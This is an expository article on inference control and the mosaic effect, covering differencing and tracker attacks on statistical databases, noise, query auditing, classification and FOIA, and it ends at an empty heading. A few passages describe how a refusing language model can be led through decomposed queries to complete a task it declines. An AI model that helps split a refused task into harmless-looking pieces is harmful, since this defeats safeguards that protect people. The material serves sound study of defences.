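# Inference control and the mosaic effect in databases, classified information and language models

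## What inference control and the mosaic effect mean

Inference control is any method that stops users from deducing protected information from answers they are allowed to see. It addresses the mosaic effect, in which items that are harmless individually reveal something harmful when combined. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Inference Control* traces the practice to the 1920s, when compilers of economic data masked the contributions of individual firms. Database designers, classification officers and judges have since faced the same problem. More recently, developers of language models (programs that generate text in response to requests) have faced it too, because a model that declines a harmful task may still complete it when a user asks for it in pieces.

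A payroll gives a small example of the effect. Suppose a department of twelve people publishes its monthly wage bill. In March the total is $62,400. One employee then leaves, nobody joins or gets a raise, and in April the total is $57,100. Each total on its own reveals almost nothing about any one person's salary, but anyone can subtract April's total from March's to find that the employee who left earned $5,300 a month.

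If $S(A)$ is the total salary of a group $A$, and $B is the same group without person $i$, then $S(A) - S(B) = x_i$, the exact salary of person $i$, however large the group is. Averages also reveal the salary if the head counts are known. Twelve times the March average minus eleven times the April average gives the same $5,300.

Comparing two totals can reveal one person's salary even when nobody has left the group. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer (1983) imagine an engineering department with one female professor. Subtracting the men's total salary from the total for all professors gives her salary. Anderson's own laboratory was a real example, with only one woman among its full professors when he wrote the first edition of his book. Programmers now call this a differencing attack, and OpenDP's *Differencing Attack* demonstrates it on income data.

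### The basic terms

A statistical database answers questions about groups of records but is meant to hide individual records. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* distinguishes two kinds. One holds only statistics, such as a published census. The other is an ordinary database in which some users may see only summaries. Denning and Schlorer give a hospital as an example of the second kind, where doctors can open patients' records but administrators can see only statistics.

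A query to such a database specifies a condition, such as "female and professor", and the records that match it are the query set. A compromise occurs when a questioner deduces a protected value from one or more permitted answers. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, distinguish positive compromise, in which the questioner learns a value, from negative compromise, in which the questioner only rules one out. In their invented college, Professor Baker gave $100 to a political campaign. Learning that figure is a positive compromise, and learning only that Baker did not give $200 is a negative one. A database can refuse queries with very small query sets, but the paper is best known for showing how a questioner can get round this precaution with a tracker, a condition that pads the forbidden set with other records.

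Whether a database is compromised also depends on what the user already knew. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, model this with two sets. One contains everything the user knows, including facts that were never in the database, and it grows with each answer. The other contains everything the user is not allowed to know. The database is compromised as soon as the two sets overlap.

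Denning and Denning's *Data Security* lists inference control beside three better-known kinds of computer security: access controls, which decide who may open a record; flow controls, which regulate where a value may go afterwards; and encryption, which protects data in transit and in storage. In the payroll example, all three could work perfectly and a reader could still work out the salary, because every reader had permission to see both totals.

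The term "mosaic effect" came into open-data policy from national and corporate security. Nextgov's *Data.gov Plus Facebook Could Cause Privacy Concerns* (2011) reports that Vivek Kundra, then the US government's chief information officer, described the effect as an obstacle to putting more federal datasets online. Two years later, the White House budget office defined the term in its open-data rules (Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues, 2013, *Open Data Policy*). The memorandum that replaced those rules, Young (2025), *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, defines the mosaic effect as the risk that combining a data asset with other available information will compromise a protected interest, such as privacy, national security or law enforcement. Agencies still use the definition. For example, Hannemann (2026), *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland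 Fire*, lists the mosaic effect among the risks to assess before a wildfire dataset goes into the public catalogue.

A refusing model is a language model that its developer has trained or filtered to decline requests judged harmful. Decomposed queries are separate requests, each acceptable alone, whose answers together complete a task the model would refuse. Experiments on such queries are recent, but the concern behind them is the same as in the payroll example.

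### Inference and aggregation

*Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems* draws the clearest distinction between inference and aggregation, two problems that people often treat as one. The National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, issued this guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues in the 1990s.

In an inference problem, someone has already decided to protect a particular fact, and the question is whether users can infer it from what they are allowed to see. The leaver's salary, for example, was confidential before either total appeared. Ashby and colleagues classify the channels through which users can infer such a fact by how firmly it follows. A deductive channel allows a formal proof, as the subtraction does. An abductive channel allows a proof only with an extra assumption. A probabilistic channel only raises the likelihood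 of the protected fact above the level its guardian can tolerate.

Anderson describes a looser case, from a system he evaluated in the 1990s that sold figures on drug prescribing with the doctors' names replaced by letters. In his sample, one doctor's weekly count drops from 31 to 9 in the third week. A sales representative who remembered which local doctor had gone skiing that week could match the letter to a name. The table doesn't prove the match, but a sales representative wouldn't need proof to use it.

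In an aggregation problem, no single item is secret, but the items are sensitive when combined. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues also describe a communications network in which a report that one circuit is down is routine, but a list of every circuit down at the same moment may show an adversary that all traffic now depends on a single link, and where to attack it.

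An aggregate can be as small as two items. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be open information while the link between them is confidential. Ashby and colleagues call this data association, and database designers can handle it fairly well by storing the link separately and labelling it as sensitive. Cardinal aggregation, their name for a collection of many items of the same type, as in the telephone book, is much harder to handle because somebody has to decide how many entries are too many. The guide describes this problem with a list of US Army units. Each unit was unclassified but the total was classified, and it was hard to get anyone to say how many units could be listed before the list became secret.

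The distinction is useful but imperfect. Ashby and colleagues observe that most policies on cardinal aggregation exist to block an inference, often one that nobody has written down. The telephone book might reveal the agency's total staff, the size of one office, or the presence of people with rare skills. If the secret is total staff, the problem becomes one of inference, and one can at least ask how good an estimate a hundred pages would support. Unless the secret is specified, there is nothing to test a rule against. Even then, the rule might not protect it. If the Army withholds its list of combat units to hide its fighting strength, a reader might still estimate that strength from the communications units that serve them. According to the guide, some researchers consider such policies fundamentally unsound.

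Decomposed queries can involve either aggregation or inference. If every step of a harmful task is in a textbook and the danger comes from having them all in the right order, the case looks like aggregation. It is inference if the innocent answers let a user work out one hard step that is the main obstacle.

### What agencies promise, classify and release

Three institutions recur in the history of the problem, and their obligations pull in different directions.

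A statistical agency, such as the US Census Bureau, depends on people and firms answering its questions truthfully. In return, it promises to use the answers only for statistics and to publish nothing that identifies a respondent. The promise also covers what readers could deduce from the published figures. For example, the British census rules that Anderson cites required that people who found their own entry in the figures be unlikely to be able to use it to deduce someone else's.

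Classifying a document restricts it to people the government has cleared to read it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* lists the four conditions for classification in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and weapons of mass destruction. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The levels of classification are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Officials may also classify a collection of individually unclassified items, called a compilation, because of what the items reveal together.

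The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), by contrast, lets any person request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 1 lets the agency withhold information that is properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 lets it withhold information that another federal statute specifically protects, if that statute leaves no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. Agencies have argued that a harmless-looking record must stay secret because of what it would reveal when combined with other records. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory, and courts have ruled on it repeatedly. Fourth Amendment law has a different "mosaic theory", which Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* explains. It concerns whether the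 government's gathering of many small facts about a person amounts to a search.

### Four questions for every case

A payroll table, an Army list and a language model that refuses requests look different, but we can compare them by asking the same four questions about each: what is protected, who else holds pieces of it, what the guardian can see, and what honest users lose because of the protection. The guardian is whoever controls the answers, such as a census office, a database program, a records officer or the company that runs a model.

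The secret in the payroll is a number in a known record, so one can check exactly whether a set of answers reveals it. What needs protecting in the telephone book is vaguer, and Ashby and colleagues insist on stating the secret clearly before making any rule about collections. Much of the later disagreement over mosaic claims seems to come from guardians who skipped this step.

Early database research often assumed that a user reasons only from what the database contains, which Ashby and colleagues call a closed-world assumption. This makes the problem tractable but is false in practice, as the skiing doctor showed. Anderson also describes a New Zealand journalist who identified many officers of the country's signals intelligence service by studying lists of military and diplomatic staff for patterns in their postings. The missing information may also come from another data provider. By 2015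 a competitor was selling British prescribing figures disguised in a different way, and a drug company with access to both systems could occasionally deduce what some doctors prescribed. Young's memorandum therefore instructs agencies to consider public data in any medium and from any source before they release their own. This is sensible but almost impossible to do in full, since nobody has an inventory of everything the public can find.

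A stateless defence judges only the current request, while a stateful one also considers earlier requests. If the payroll office answers any question about five or more people, a stateless check would allow totals for two groups that differ by one person, whereas a stateful check could detect the difference. Anderson doubts that this helps much in practice, because the processing grows with the history, often exponentially, and it is extremely hard to be sure that users are not colluding or that one user has not registered under two names. The defence has to protect against the whole coalition, meaning the people or accounts that pool their answers, and the guardian may be unable to tell who belongs to it.

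Inference controls can make a database less useful to honest users. Denning and Schlorer judge each control by its security, its running cost and its information loss, which they measure by the harmless statistics it withholds unnecessarily and the noise it adds to the rest. Anderson shows how large the loss can be with a table of average examination marks for pairs of subjects, in which only two students took one particular pair. Publishing their average would let either student work out the other's mark, so the university hides it. A reader could still recover it from the row and column averages, so the university must also hide three cells that were harmless in themselves. With $m$ attributes, hiding one cell generally means hiding $2^m - 1$ others, which is seven for three attributes and thirty-one for five.

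Secrecy rules also take up working time. Ashby and colleagues list what an organisation needs besides protection: staff who can get the information their jobs require, affordable operations, and easy dealings with outsiders who have no clearance. The Army could have solved its problem with the list by classifying every unit on it, but it kept the individual entries unclassified because its daily business depended on them.

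## The tracker attack on databases that refuse small queries

A program that answers questions about groups has to refuse questions about a group of one, and the obvious way to do this is to set a minimum query set size. Such a minimum does not keep individual records confidential, because a questioner can usually pad the forbidden group with a tracker and subtract the padding afterwards. In the 1970s, many designers and users believed that a minimum size was enough to protect individual records.

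### Why the rule needs two limits

*Getting a Personal Dossier from a Statistical Data Bank* (Hoffman and Miller, 1970) showed how a data bank with no minimum query size could reveal facts about one person. Its imaginary data bank returned only counts and did not need to store names. Suppose a questioner knows nine ordinary facts about Richard Roe, such as his age, his profession, the number of his children and the years of his degrees. If exactly one person in the data bank matches all nine, the questioner can add a tenth condition, "has been convicted of a felony", and ask again. A count of 1 means Roe has a conviction, and a count of 0 means he has none.

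A minimum query size stops the attack on Roe, but it would not have stopped Hoffman and Miller's other attack. In that one, seven facts about John Doe match 57 people. Adding "salary exceeds $50,000" leaves the count at 57, so Doe must earn more than that. This works only when everyone in the group shares the trait, which Hoffman and Miller thought likely only in small groups. They noted that census bureaus already avoided publishing small counts.

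A minimum query size also fails if the program answers queries about nearly everybody. Denning and colleagues show this with their invented college, which has records on twelve people.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($000) | Political contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 | 100 |
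| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 200 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
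| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 | 0 |

The questioner wants to find Dodd's salary and knows that she is the only female computer science professor. The program refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors, because only one record matches. But it gives the total for all twelve people, $194,000, and the total for everyone except female computer science professors, $179,000. Subtracting the second total from the first gives Dodd's salary, $15,000.

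The rule therefore also needs an upper limit. If the database has $n$ records, the program answers a query only when the query set has at least $k$ records and at most $n-k$, where the designer chooses $k$. With $k=2$, the college's program answers only queries that match between two and ten people. The designer cannot set $k$ above $n/2$, because then the program would answer nothing.

### Finding one person's salary

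*Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank* (Schlörer, 1975) described a way to retrieve a complete personal record despite conventional restrictions of this sort. The questioner needed enough prior knowledge to identify the record, and a query language that offered AND plus either NOT or OR. Denning and colleagues call the method the individual tracker because the questioner builds it from prior knowledge about one individual.

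For Dodd, the questioner splits the description "female computer science professor" into two parts, "female" and "computer science professor". The tracker is "female and not a computer science professor". There are five women in the college and four of them match the tracker, so with $k=2$ the program answers queries about either group. Subtracting the counts, $5-4=1$, confirms that the description fits one person. The five women earn $90,000 in total and the four earn $75,000, so in thousands of dollars

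$$90-75=15.$$

This is the payroll subtraction again, except that the questioner has now chosen both groups so that they pass the size check.

Schlörer's original version used only counts, so a questioner had to guess the salary. To test a guess of $25,000, they would count the people who match the tracker or are women earning $25,000. Cook and Knapp, the two women who earn that much, already match the tracker, so the count stays at four and the guess is wrong. A guess of $15,000 adds Dodd and raises the count to five, so it is right. Denning and colleagues credit Palme with the much faster method of subtracting totals.

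If the two groups are too small, the questioner can add the same irrelevant people to both, and the additions cancel in the subtraction. The method still needs a description that fits only one person. Someone who knew only that Dodd was a woman in computer science would find two such women, Dodd and the student Irons, and could learn that one of them earned $15,000 but not which one.

### One tracker for every record

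An individual tracker works for only one target, so the questioner needs a new one for each target. The main advance of Denning and colleagues was the general tracker, a single condition that lets a questioner work out the answer to any query the program refuses.

Let $C$ be the forbidden condition and $q(C)$ the count or total that the questioner wants. A general tracker $T$ is any condition whose query set has between $2k$ and $n-2k$ records. The questioner first finds the figure for the whole database, $Q$, which the program will not give directly because the query set would be too large:

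$$Q=q(T)+q(\text{not }T).$$

If $C$ matches fewer than $k$ records, then

$$q(C)=q(C\text{ or }T)+q(C\text{ or not }T)-Q.$$

The equation holds because a record inside $C$ appears in both queries on the right, while a record outside $C$ appears in exactly one, depending on whether it matches $T$. Subtracting $Q$ removes every record once and leaves only the records in $C$.

The size check lets all four queries through. $T$ has between $2k$ and $n-2k$ records, and so does "not $T$", since it contains all the records not in $T$. Both are within the permitted range. The set "$C$ or $T$" has at least as many records as $T$, so it has at least $2k$. Since $C$ has fewer than $k$ records and $T$ has at most $n-2k$, "$C$ or $T$" has fewer than $k+(n-2k)=n-k$. The same argument holds for "$C$ or not $T$".

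In the college, a general tracker for $k=2$ must match between four and eight people. Seven are men, so "male" is a general tracker. The men earn $104,000 and the women $90,000, which gives $Q$ as $194,000. The condition "female computer science professor, or male" matches eight people who earn $119,000. The condition "female computer science professor, or not male" matches the five women, who earn $90,000. In thousands of dollars, Dodd's salary is

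$$119+90-194=15.$$

The questioner can use "male" again to find Flynn's salary, Jones's contribution or anything else in the table. The questioner can also use it to recover answers that the program withholds because the query set is too large. Eleven of the twelve people are male or professors, so the program refuses to give their total contributions. The questioner works out the figure for the remaining person, Irons, who gave $10, and subtracts it from the overall total of $1,195 to get $1,185. Answering a forbidden query never takes more than six permitted queries.

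The questioner can do this arithmetic without knowing anything about anyone in the database, but can link the $15,000 to Dodd only if they know that she is the college's female computer science professor.

### Raising the limit

A designer might respond by increasing $k$. A general tracker can exist only if $2k$ is no larger than $n-2k$, so $k$ must be at most $n/4$. In the college, setting $k=4$ rules out every general tracker. The program then answers only queries that match between four and eight people.

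For this case Denning and colleagues introduce the double tracker, a pair of conditions $T$ and $U$ in which everyone who matches $T$ also matches $U$. The query set of $T$ must have between $k$ and $n-2k$ records, and that of $U$ between $2k$ and $n-k$. Such pairs can exist for any $k$ up to $n/3$. The formula for a small forbidden set is

$$q(C)=q(C\text{ or }T)-q(T)+q(U)-q(U\text{ without the records in both }C\text{ and }T).$$

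The first two terms give the figure for the part of $C$ that lies outside $T$. The last two restore any part that lies inside it. With $k=4$, the questioner can take "mathematics" as $T$, which matches four people, and "professor" as $U$, which matches eight. Everyone in the mathematics department is a professor, so the pair qualifies. Dodd's political contribution comes out as

$$950-900+1150-1150=50.$$

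The last two terms cancel here because no computer science professor belongs to the mathematics department. A questioner who knew that could have stopped after the first subtraction. Denning and Schlörer call a pad used this way a union tracker. In their example, a table of 165 records has a sensitive cell with one record and a neighbouring cell with seven. The questioner asks for the count in the two cells together, then the count in the neighbouring cell, and subtracts to get $8-7=1$. The same pad works for salaries because totals add up in the same way.

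The double tracker shows that even a very restrictive limit on query size gives little protection. With $k$ at $n/3$, a hospital database of 900 patients would answer no question about fewer than 300 of them or more than 600. A doctor studying an uncommon disease would get nothing from it, while a questioner with a suitable pair of conditions could still read individual records.

For $k$ above $n/3$, Denning and colleagues did not know of a method that works for every query, and they thought the question too complex to be worth pursuing. But they found that they could almost always attack a particular target. A condition that isn't a general tracker can still work on one person. With $k=3$, for instance, a general tracker for the college must match exactly six people. "Statistics" matches only three and fails against the two administrators, but it gives Dodd's salary correctly.

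### How easily a questioner finds one

Trackers are common, which makes the attack more serious. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker must exist whenever $n$ is at least $4k$ and queries can distinguish at least $2k+1$ classes of records. For $k=2$, that means at least eight records and five classes. The college has twelve people with seven different salaries, so salary alone provides enough classes.

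The proof starts by choosing $4k$ records with at least one from every class. When that many classes share only $4k$ records, some must contribute a single record each, and these make it always possible to pick a group of classes that contributes exactly half, or $2k$. In the whole database, the classes in this group have at least $2k$ records, and at most $n-2k$, since only $n-4k$ records were outside the original choice. A condition that selects those classes is therefore a general tracker.

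With fewer classes, a tracker may or may not exist. If $k=2$ and eight records fall into classes of one, one, one and five, a tracker would have to match exactly four records, but every combination of these classes contains either at most three records or at least five. If the records instead fell into two classes of four, each class would be a tracker.

Real records are usually much more varied than this. Schlörer had examined a medical database in which 98 of 100 randomly chosen records could be identified uniquely by ten or fewer characteristics. Someone who already knew ten characteristics of a patient could find an individual tracker within $2^{10}=1{,}024$ queries by trying the different ways to split the description. He also found that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible query sets qualify as general trackers, so a questioner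 could find one by guessing.

The equal-frequency assumption is generous, and Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had definitively studied the search in real databases. Still, variety among the records seems to make a tracker more likely, and that variety is also what makes a database interesting to a statistician.

### Repairs and their costs

The size limit is a stateless defence, but its upper limit accounts for one possible subtraction by protecting the people whom a query leaves out. Friedman and Hoffman proposed extending this protection by checking every other set whose figures a questioner could derive from the answer. Denning and Schlörer found that there are too many such sets to check. For a condition that combines several attributes freely, the program would have to check every cell in the table formed by those attributes, and a single sensitive cell would block the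 whole table. Allowing only conditions joined by AND reduces the work, but the check still does not always guarantee security.

Limiting the query language does not solve the problem by itself either, because a questioner can add and subtract the answers to simple queries to get the answer to a complicated one.

#### Limiting the overlap between queries

A tracker attack relies on queries that share most of their records, so another option is to refuse a query that overlaps too much with an earlier one. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton worked out how much this would slow a questioner down. They assumed that every query asks for the total of exactly $s$ records, that no two queries share more than $r$ records, and that the questioner already knows $l$ of the values. The questioner then needs at least

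$$1+\frac{s-(l+1)}{r}$$

queries to learn a new value. The reason is that every unwanted unknown has to cancel, and it can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query brings in $s$ records, of which at most $l+1$ can be left to appear only once. Each later query can revisit no more than $r$ of the others.

If each query covers 100 records, no two queries share more than one record, and the questioner knows nothing beforehand, the questioner needs at least 100 queries. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton also constructed an attack that succeeds in 199 queries if the database has at least 9,901 records. Their results imply that no sequence of permitted queries can succeed on a database with fewer than 5,050 records, because it has too few records for 100 queries that overlap so little.

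Unlike the size limit, this provides a real guarantee, but only under strict conditions. A looser overlap limit can fail badly. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton give an example with nine political contributors and twelve published totals, each covering three contributors. No two totals share more than two people, so no single subtraction isolates anyone, but solving the totals as simultaneous equations still reveals all nine contributions.

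The control also obstructs honest users. Someone studying pay would want the total for all employees, then the totals for men and for women, but both of these groups are contained entirely in the first. Once the program had released a total for the whole database, it would have to refuse almost every other query. Denning and Schlörer concluded for this reason that the control was of no practical interest. The program would also have to compare each new query with all the earlier ones, as more refined forms of query auditing must.

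#### Answering from a random sample

Every attack described so far depends on the questioner's control over exactly which records go into an answer. In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), Denning proposed removing that control by having the program leave out a few records at random from each query set. The program keeps each record with probability $p$ and computes the answer from those that remain.

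The program uses the wording of the condition and a code for each record to choose which records to sample, so the same query always gets the same answer. If it made a new random choice each time, a questioner could repeat the query and average out the error. Two different conditions get different samples even when they cover almost the same people, so subtracting one answer from the other gives an unreliable result.

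For a query set of $m$ records, the typical relative error in a count is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pm}}.$$

With $p=0.9375$, the program leaves out about one record in sixteen, and the error is about 1 per cent for a set of 667 records. That is acceptable for statistical work, but it defeats a tracker. If the questioner pads one record with 500 others, the typical error in the answer is about six records, far more than the one record the questioner is trying to isolate.

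Denning tested this with 50 random tracker attacks on simulated databases of three sizes. The questioner's estimates of a frequency were off by an average of 2.22 times the true value with 100 records, 4.48 times with 500 and 7.59 times with 1,000. The larger databases gave better protection because their padding was also larger.

A questioner can recover some of the lost precision by rewording a query and averaging the answers. "Male and at least 50 years old" selects the same people as "not female and not under 50", but the program draws a different sample for each wording, so averaging enough answers removes the error. With $p=0.9375$, Denning calculated that about 100 rewordings would be enough to estimate a count of 100 people to within one record. Larger groups require more queries. To get a salary to within 10 per cent with a tracker covering half of a database of 20,000 people, the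 questioner would need more than 85,000 estimates of a single average. That is too many to type by hand, but Denning recognised that a computer might generate the queries systematically.

The natural fix is to recognise equivalent queries and give them the same sample, but no efficient method reduces every condition to a standard form. The program could instead make a first pass through the data and choose the sample from the records themselves, so that rewording a query would not change the sample. A questioner could still divide the group in several ways, for example into women under and over 20 and into women who are and are not pregnant, and add up the parts each time. Denning suggested monitoring for such patterns. Her experiments did not settle the harder problem of how much noise a database needs to protect against an unlimited number of questions.

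If $p$ is high, the program will usually keep the record in a query set of one, so a reported count of one is probably correct. Denning therefore recommended keeping a minimum query set size in addition to sampling. By 1983, Denning and Schlörer thought that simple restrictions combined with modest noise could make many applications acceptably secure.

That judgement is compatible with the earlier paper, in which Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot both keep individual records completely secret and give exact statistics for arbitrary subsets of the population. The judgement allows for inexact answers and some remaining risk.

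## Auditors that check each new query against the history

A tracker gets past a size limit because the program checks each query without comparing it to the totals already released. An auditor is a program that records those totals and checks the record before releasing another. *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) informally defines auditing as examining past actions to check whether they conformed to official policy. In a statistical database, the policy is to prevent any compromise.

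In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes offline from online auditing. An offline auditor receives a list of queries with their true answers and checks whether a disclosure has already happened. An online auditor receives queries one at a time and decides whether to answer each one. In the most obvious design, it computes the true answer, adds it to the record and runs the offline check. If the enlarged record reveals a protected value, the auditor refuses to answer. Otherwise it releases and stores the answer. This design has a serious flaw for some kinds of query, but it works well for totals of ordinary numbers.

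### Testing totals with a matrix

Chin and Ozsoyoglu developed the standard test for totals in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (1982). *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) explains it with an example of four students.

| Student | Sex | Home | Department | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | New York | Computer science | 82 |
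| 2 | M | Washington | Mechanical engineering | 75 |
| 3 | M | Washington | Computer science | 71 |
| 4 | F | New York | Computer science | 83 |

The auditor keeps a matrix with a column for each student and a row for each query it has answered. An entry is 1 if the query covers the student and 0 if it does not. The total for New York covers students 1 and 4 and comes to 165. The total for computer science covers students 1, 3 and 4 and comes to 236. The two rows are

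$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the first row from the second gives $(0,0,1,0)$, which isolates student 3. The same subtraction on the answers gives $236-165=71$, that student's score. The auditor can release either total but not both, so it refuses whichever comes second.

A questioner can also combine more than two answers. Suppose the auditor has released the total for students 1 and 2, which is 157, and the total for students 2 and 3, which is 146. Someone then asks for the total for students 1 and 3, which is 153. Subtracting one of these totals from another never reveals anyone's score, but adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives $157+153-146=164$, which is twice student 1's score.

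To catch every such combination, the auditor simplifies the matrix by elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, and looks for a row with only one non-zero entry. If there is none, no arithmetic on the answers can isolate a student's score, because for each student there is another set of scores that gives the same totals but changes that student's score. If the questioner has only the New York total, for example, student 1 might have scored 92 and student 4 might have scored 73.

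The test is exact, and it needs only the membership of each query, not the scores. But it limits how much the database can ever release. With $n$ people, the auditor can answer at most $n-1$ independent queries, meaning queries where none follows from the others, because $n$ independent totals would reveal everyone's value. In the example, it can safely release the totals for students 1 and 2, for 2 and 3, and for 3 and 4. After that, it must always refuse the computer science total, even to a researcher who has never asked anything before. Keeping a separate query history for each user would avoid this, but users could then pool their answers.

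Shieh and Lin show that deleting a student's column when the student leaves can also disclose a score. Suppose the auditor has released the computer science total of 236, and student 1 then leaves. Without column 1, the old row covers only students 3 and 4, so the auditor treats the new computer science total as already released. The new total is 154, so student 1's score is $236-154=82$.

Deleting a column can also cause a false alarm. If the auditor has released only the New York total when student 1 leaves, the shortened row contains a single 1, for student 4, although nobody can work out student 4's score. The auditor therefore has to keep columns for people who have left, and the matrix can grow without limit while the database stays small. For this reason Chin restricted the method to databases that do not change. Shieh and Lin improved the method by deleting a departed person's column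 once everyone connected to that person through past queries has left too. They also save space by using a single column for any group of people that each query so far has included or excluded as a whole.

### When the protected values are yes or no

The matrix test assumes a value could be any number. Suppose instead that the database records whether each person has a disease, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Somebody asks for the total over three people, and the answer is 3. The matrix has one row, $(1,1,1)$, which isolates nobody, yet all three people must have the disease.

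Several harmless-looking totals can have the same effect. Shmatikov gives this example with four people:

$$x+y+w=1,\qquad y+z=1,\qquad x+z=1.$$

The second and third totals imply that $x$ and $y$ are equal. They cannot both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2. So both are 0, and $z$ and $w$ are 1. The matrix test detects no problem because $x=y=z=\tfrac12$ and $w=0$ would fit equally well if fractions were possible.

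Auditing is still tractable when the values are limited to a range. If scores can be any number between 0 and 100, the auditor can calculate the lowest and highest score each student could have, given the answers so far, by solving a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. However, *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes existing auditors of this kind as needing a lot of time and storage. Auditing becomes much harder when each value must be one of a few separate possibilities.

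Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, proved that auditing totals of yes-or-no values is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class coNP. A question belongs to coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The auditor's question is whether the query answers reveal Ann's value. To prove that they do not, one needs only two possible databases that match every answer, one where Ann's value is yes and one where it is no. Nobody knows a comparably short proof for every "yes", since it would have to rule out all the alternatives, and 100 people have $2^{100}$ possible combinations of values. No known method solves coNP-hard problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

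Auditing is hard because totals can encode puzzles. A total of 1 over three people means that exactly one of them is a yes. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) points out that combinations of such conditions can express any logical condition on yes-or-no values. A set of totals can therefore encode a hard puzzle and include a person who must be a yes if the puzzle has no solution but could be a no if it has one. An auditor that could tell whether the totals reveal this person's value could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

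This result describes the worst case. A hospital's ordinary queries may contain no such puzzle, and a good solver might check them in seconds. But the questioner chooses the queries, so a designer who wants a guarantee can't assume they will be easy to check.

### Easier queries and a cautious shortcut

Kleinberg and colleagues found an efficient exact method for one-dimensional ranges. The program sorts people by one attribute, such as age, and each query covers everyone within a range of that attribute. To see why this is easier, let the running total $P_j$ be the number of yes values among the first $j$ people. The total for people $a$ to $b$ is $P_b-P_{a-1}$, and each running total equals the one before it or is one higher.

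Suppose the first two people have a total of 1, and people 2 to 4 have a total of 3. The running total rises by 3 across people 2, 3 and 4, so all three are yeses. Since the first two people include only one yes, person 1 is a no. A computer can solve any number of conditions like these efficiently, because each one limits only the difference between two running totals. If queries can select by two attributes, such as age and income, the problem becomes hard again.

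For general queries, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed an approximate auditor that never releases an unsafe set of answers but sometimes refuses a safe one. It checks whether each person has a partner with the opposite value who has appeared in exactly the same queries. If so, the two could swap values without changing any answer, so the answers cannot reveal which of them has which value.

Consider four patients whose values are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The auditor can release the total for patients 1 and 2, because they are partners, as are patients 3 and 4. If somebody then asks for the total for patients 2 and 3, patient 2 will have appeared in two queries and patient 1 in only one. They would no longer be partners, so the auditor refuses. The answer would have been safe, because both totals are 1 and the first three values could be either 1, 0 and 1 or 0, 1 and 0.

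Jonsson and Krokhin classified the types of query that an auditor can check exactly in a reasonable time when each value has a limited number of possibilities. In general, an auditor can check one person by trying each possible value for that person and testing whether the other people's values can still match the answers. If only one value passes, the answers disclose it. The method is fast when each test is fast, which depends on the query type.

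| Query type | Possible values | Exact auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum only, or minimum only | Any finite set | Easy |
| Maximum and minimum together | 0 and 1 | Hard |
| Total | 0 and 1 | Hard |
| Total modulo the number of possible values | 0, 1, 2 and so on | Easy |
| Arithmetic mean | 0 and 1 | Hard |
| Geometric mean | 0 and 1 | Easy |
| Geometric mean | 1 and 2 | Hard |
| Median | 0 and 1 | Hard |

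A total modulo 2 reveals only whether the number of yeses is odd or even. The geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ values. If each value is 0 or 1, it reveals only whether all of them are 1. If each value is 1 or 2, it reveals how many are 2, so it is as hard to audit as an ordinary total.

Maximum queries are easy to check. Suppose the highest value among people 1 and 2 is 9, and the highest among people 1 and 3 is 4. Person 1 can have at most 4, so person 2 must have the 9. The 4 could belong to either person 1 or person 3. In general, the auditor finds the lowest maximum that applies to each person, and a person's value is exposed if only they could account for one of the answers. Minimum queries work the same way in reverse. Checking a mix of the two is hard for yes-or-no values, because a maximum of 1 means "at least one yes" and a minimum of 0 means "at least one no",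 and together these conditions can encode hard logic puzzles.

Jonsson and Krokhin showed that every query type outside the easy group is coNP-complete if a conjecture about constraint problems holds. Bulatov and Zhuk independently proved that conjecture in 2017. This is a problem for practical databases, because the coNP-complete types include totals and averages, which are what most statisticians want.

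An auditor that checks only for exact disclosure would let a questioner narrow a person's illness to two possibilities. Jonsson and Krokhin therefore also studied auditors that detect when only $K$ possible values remain. For attributes with at least three possible values, they constructed query types for which detecting exact disclosure is easy but detecting a narrowing to two values is coNP-complete.

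### How a refusal can disclose the answer

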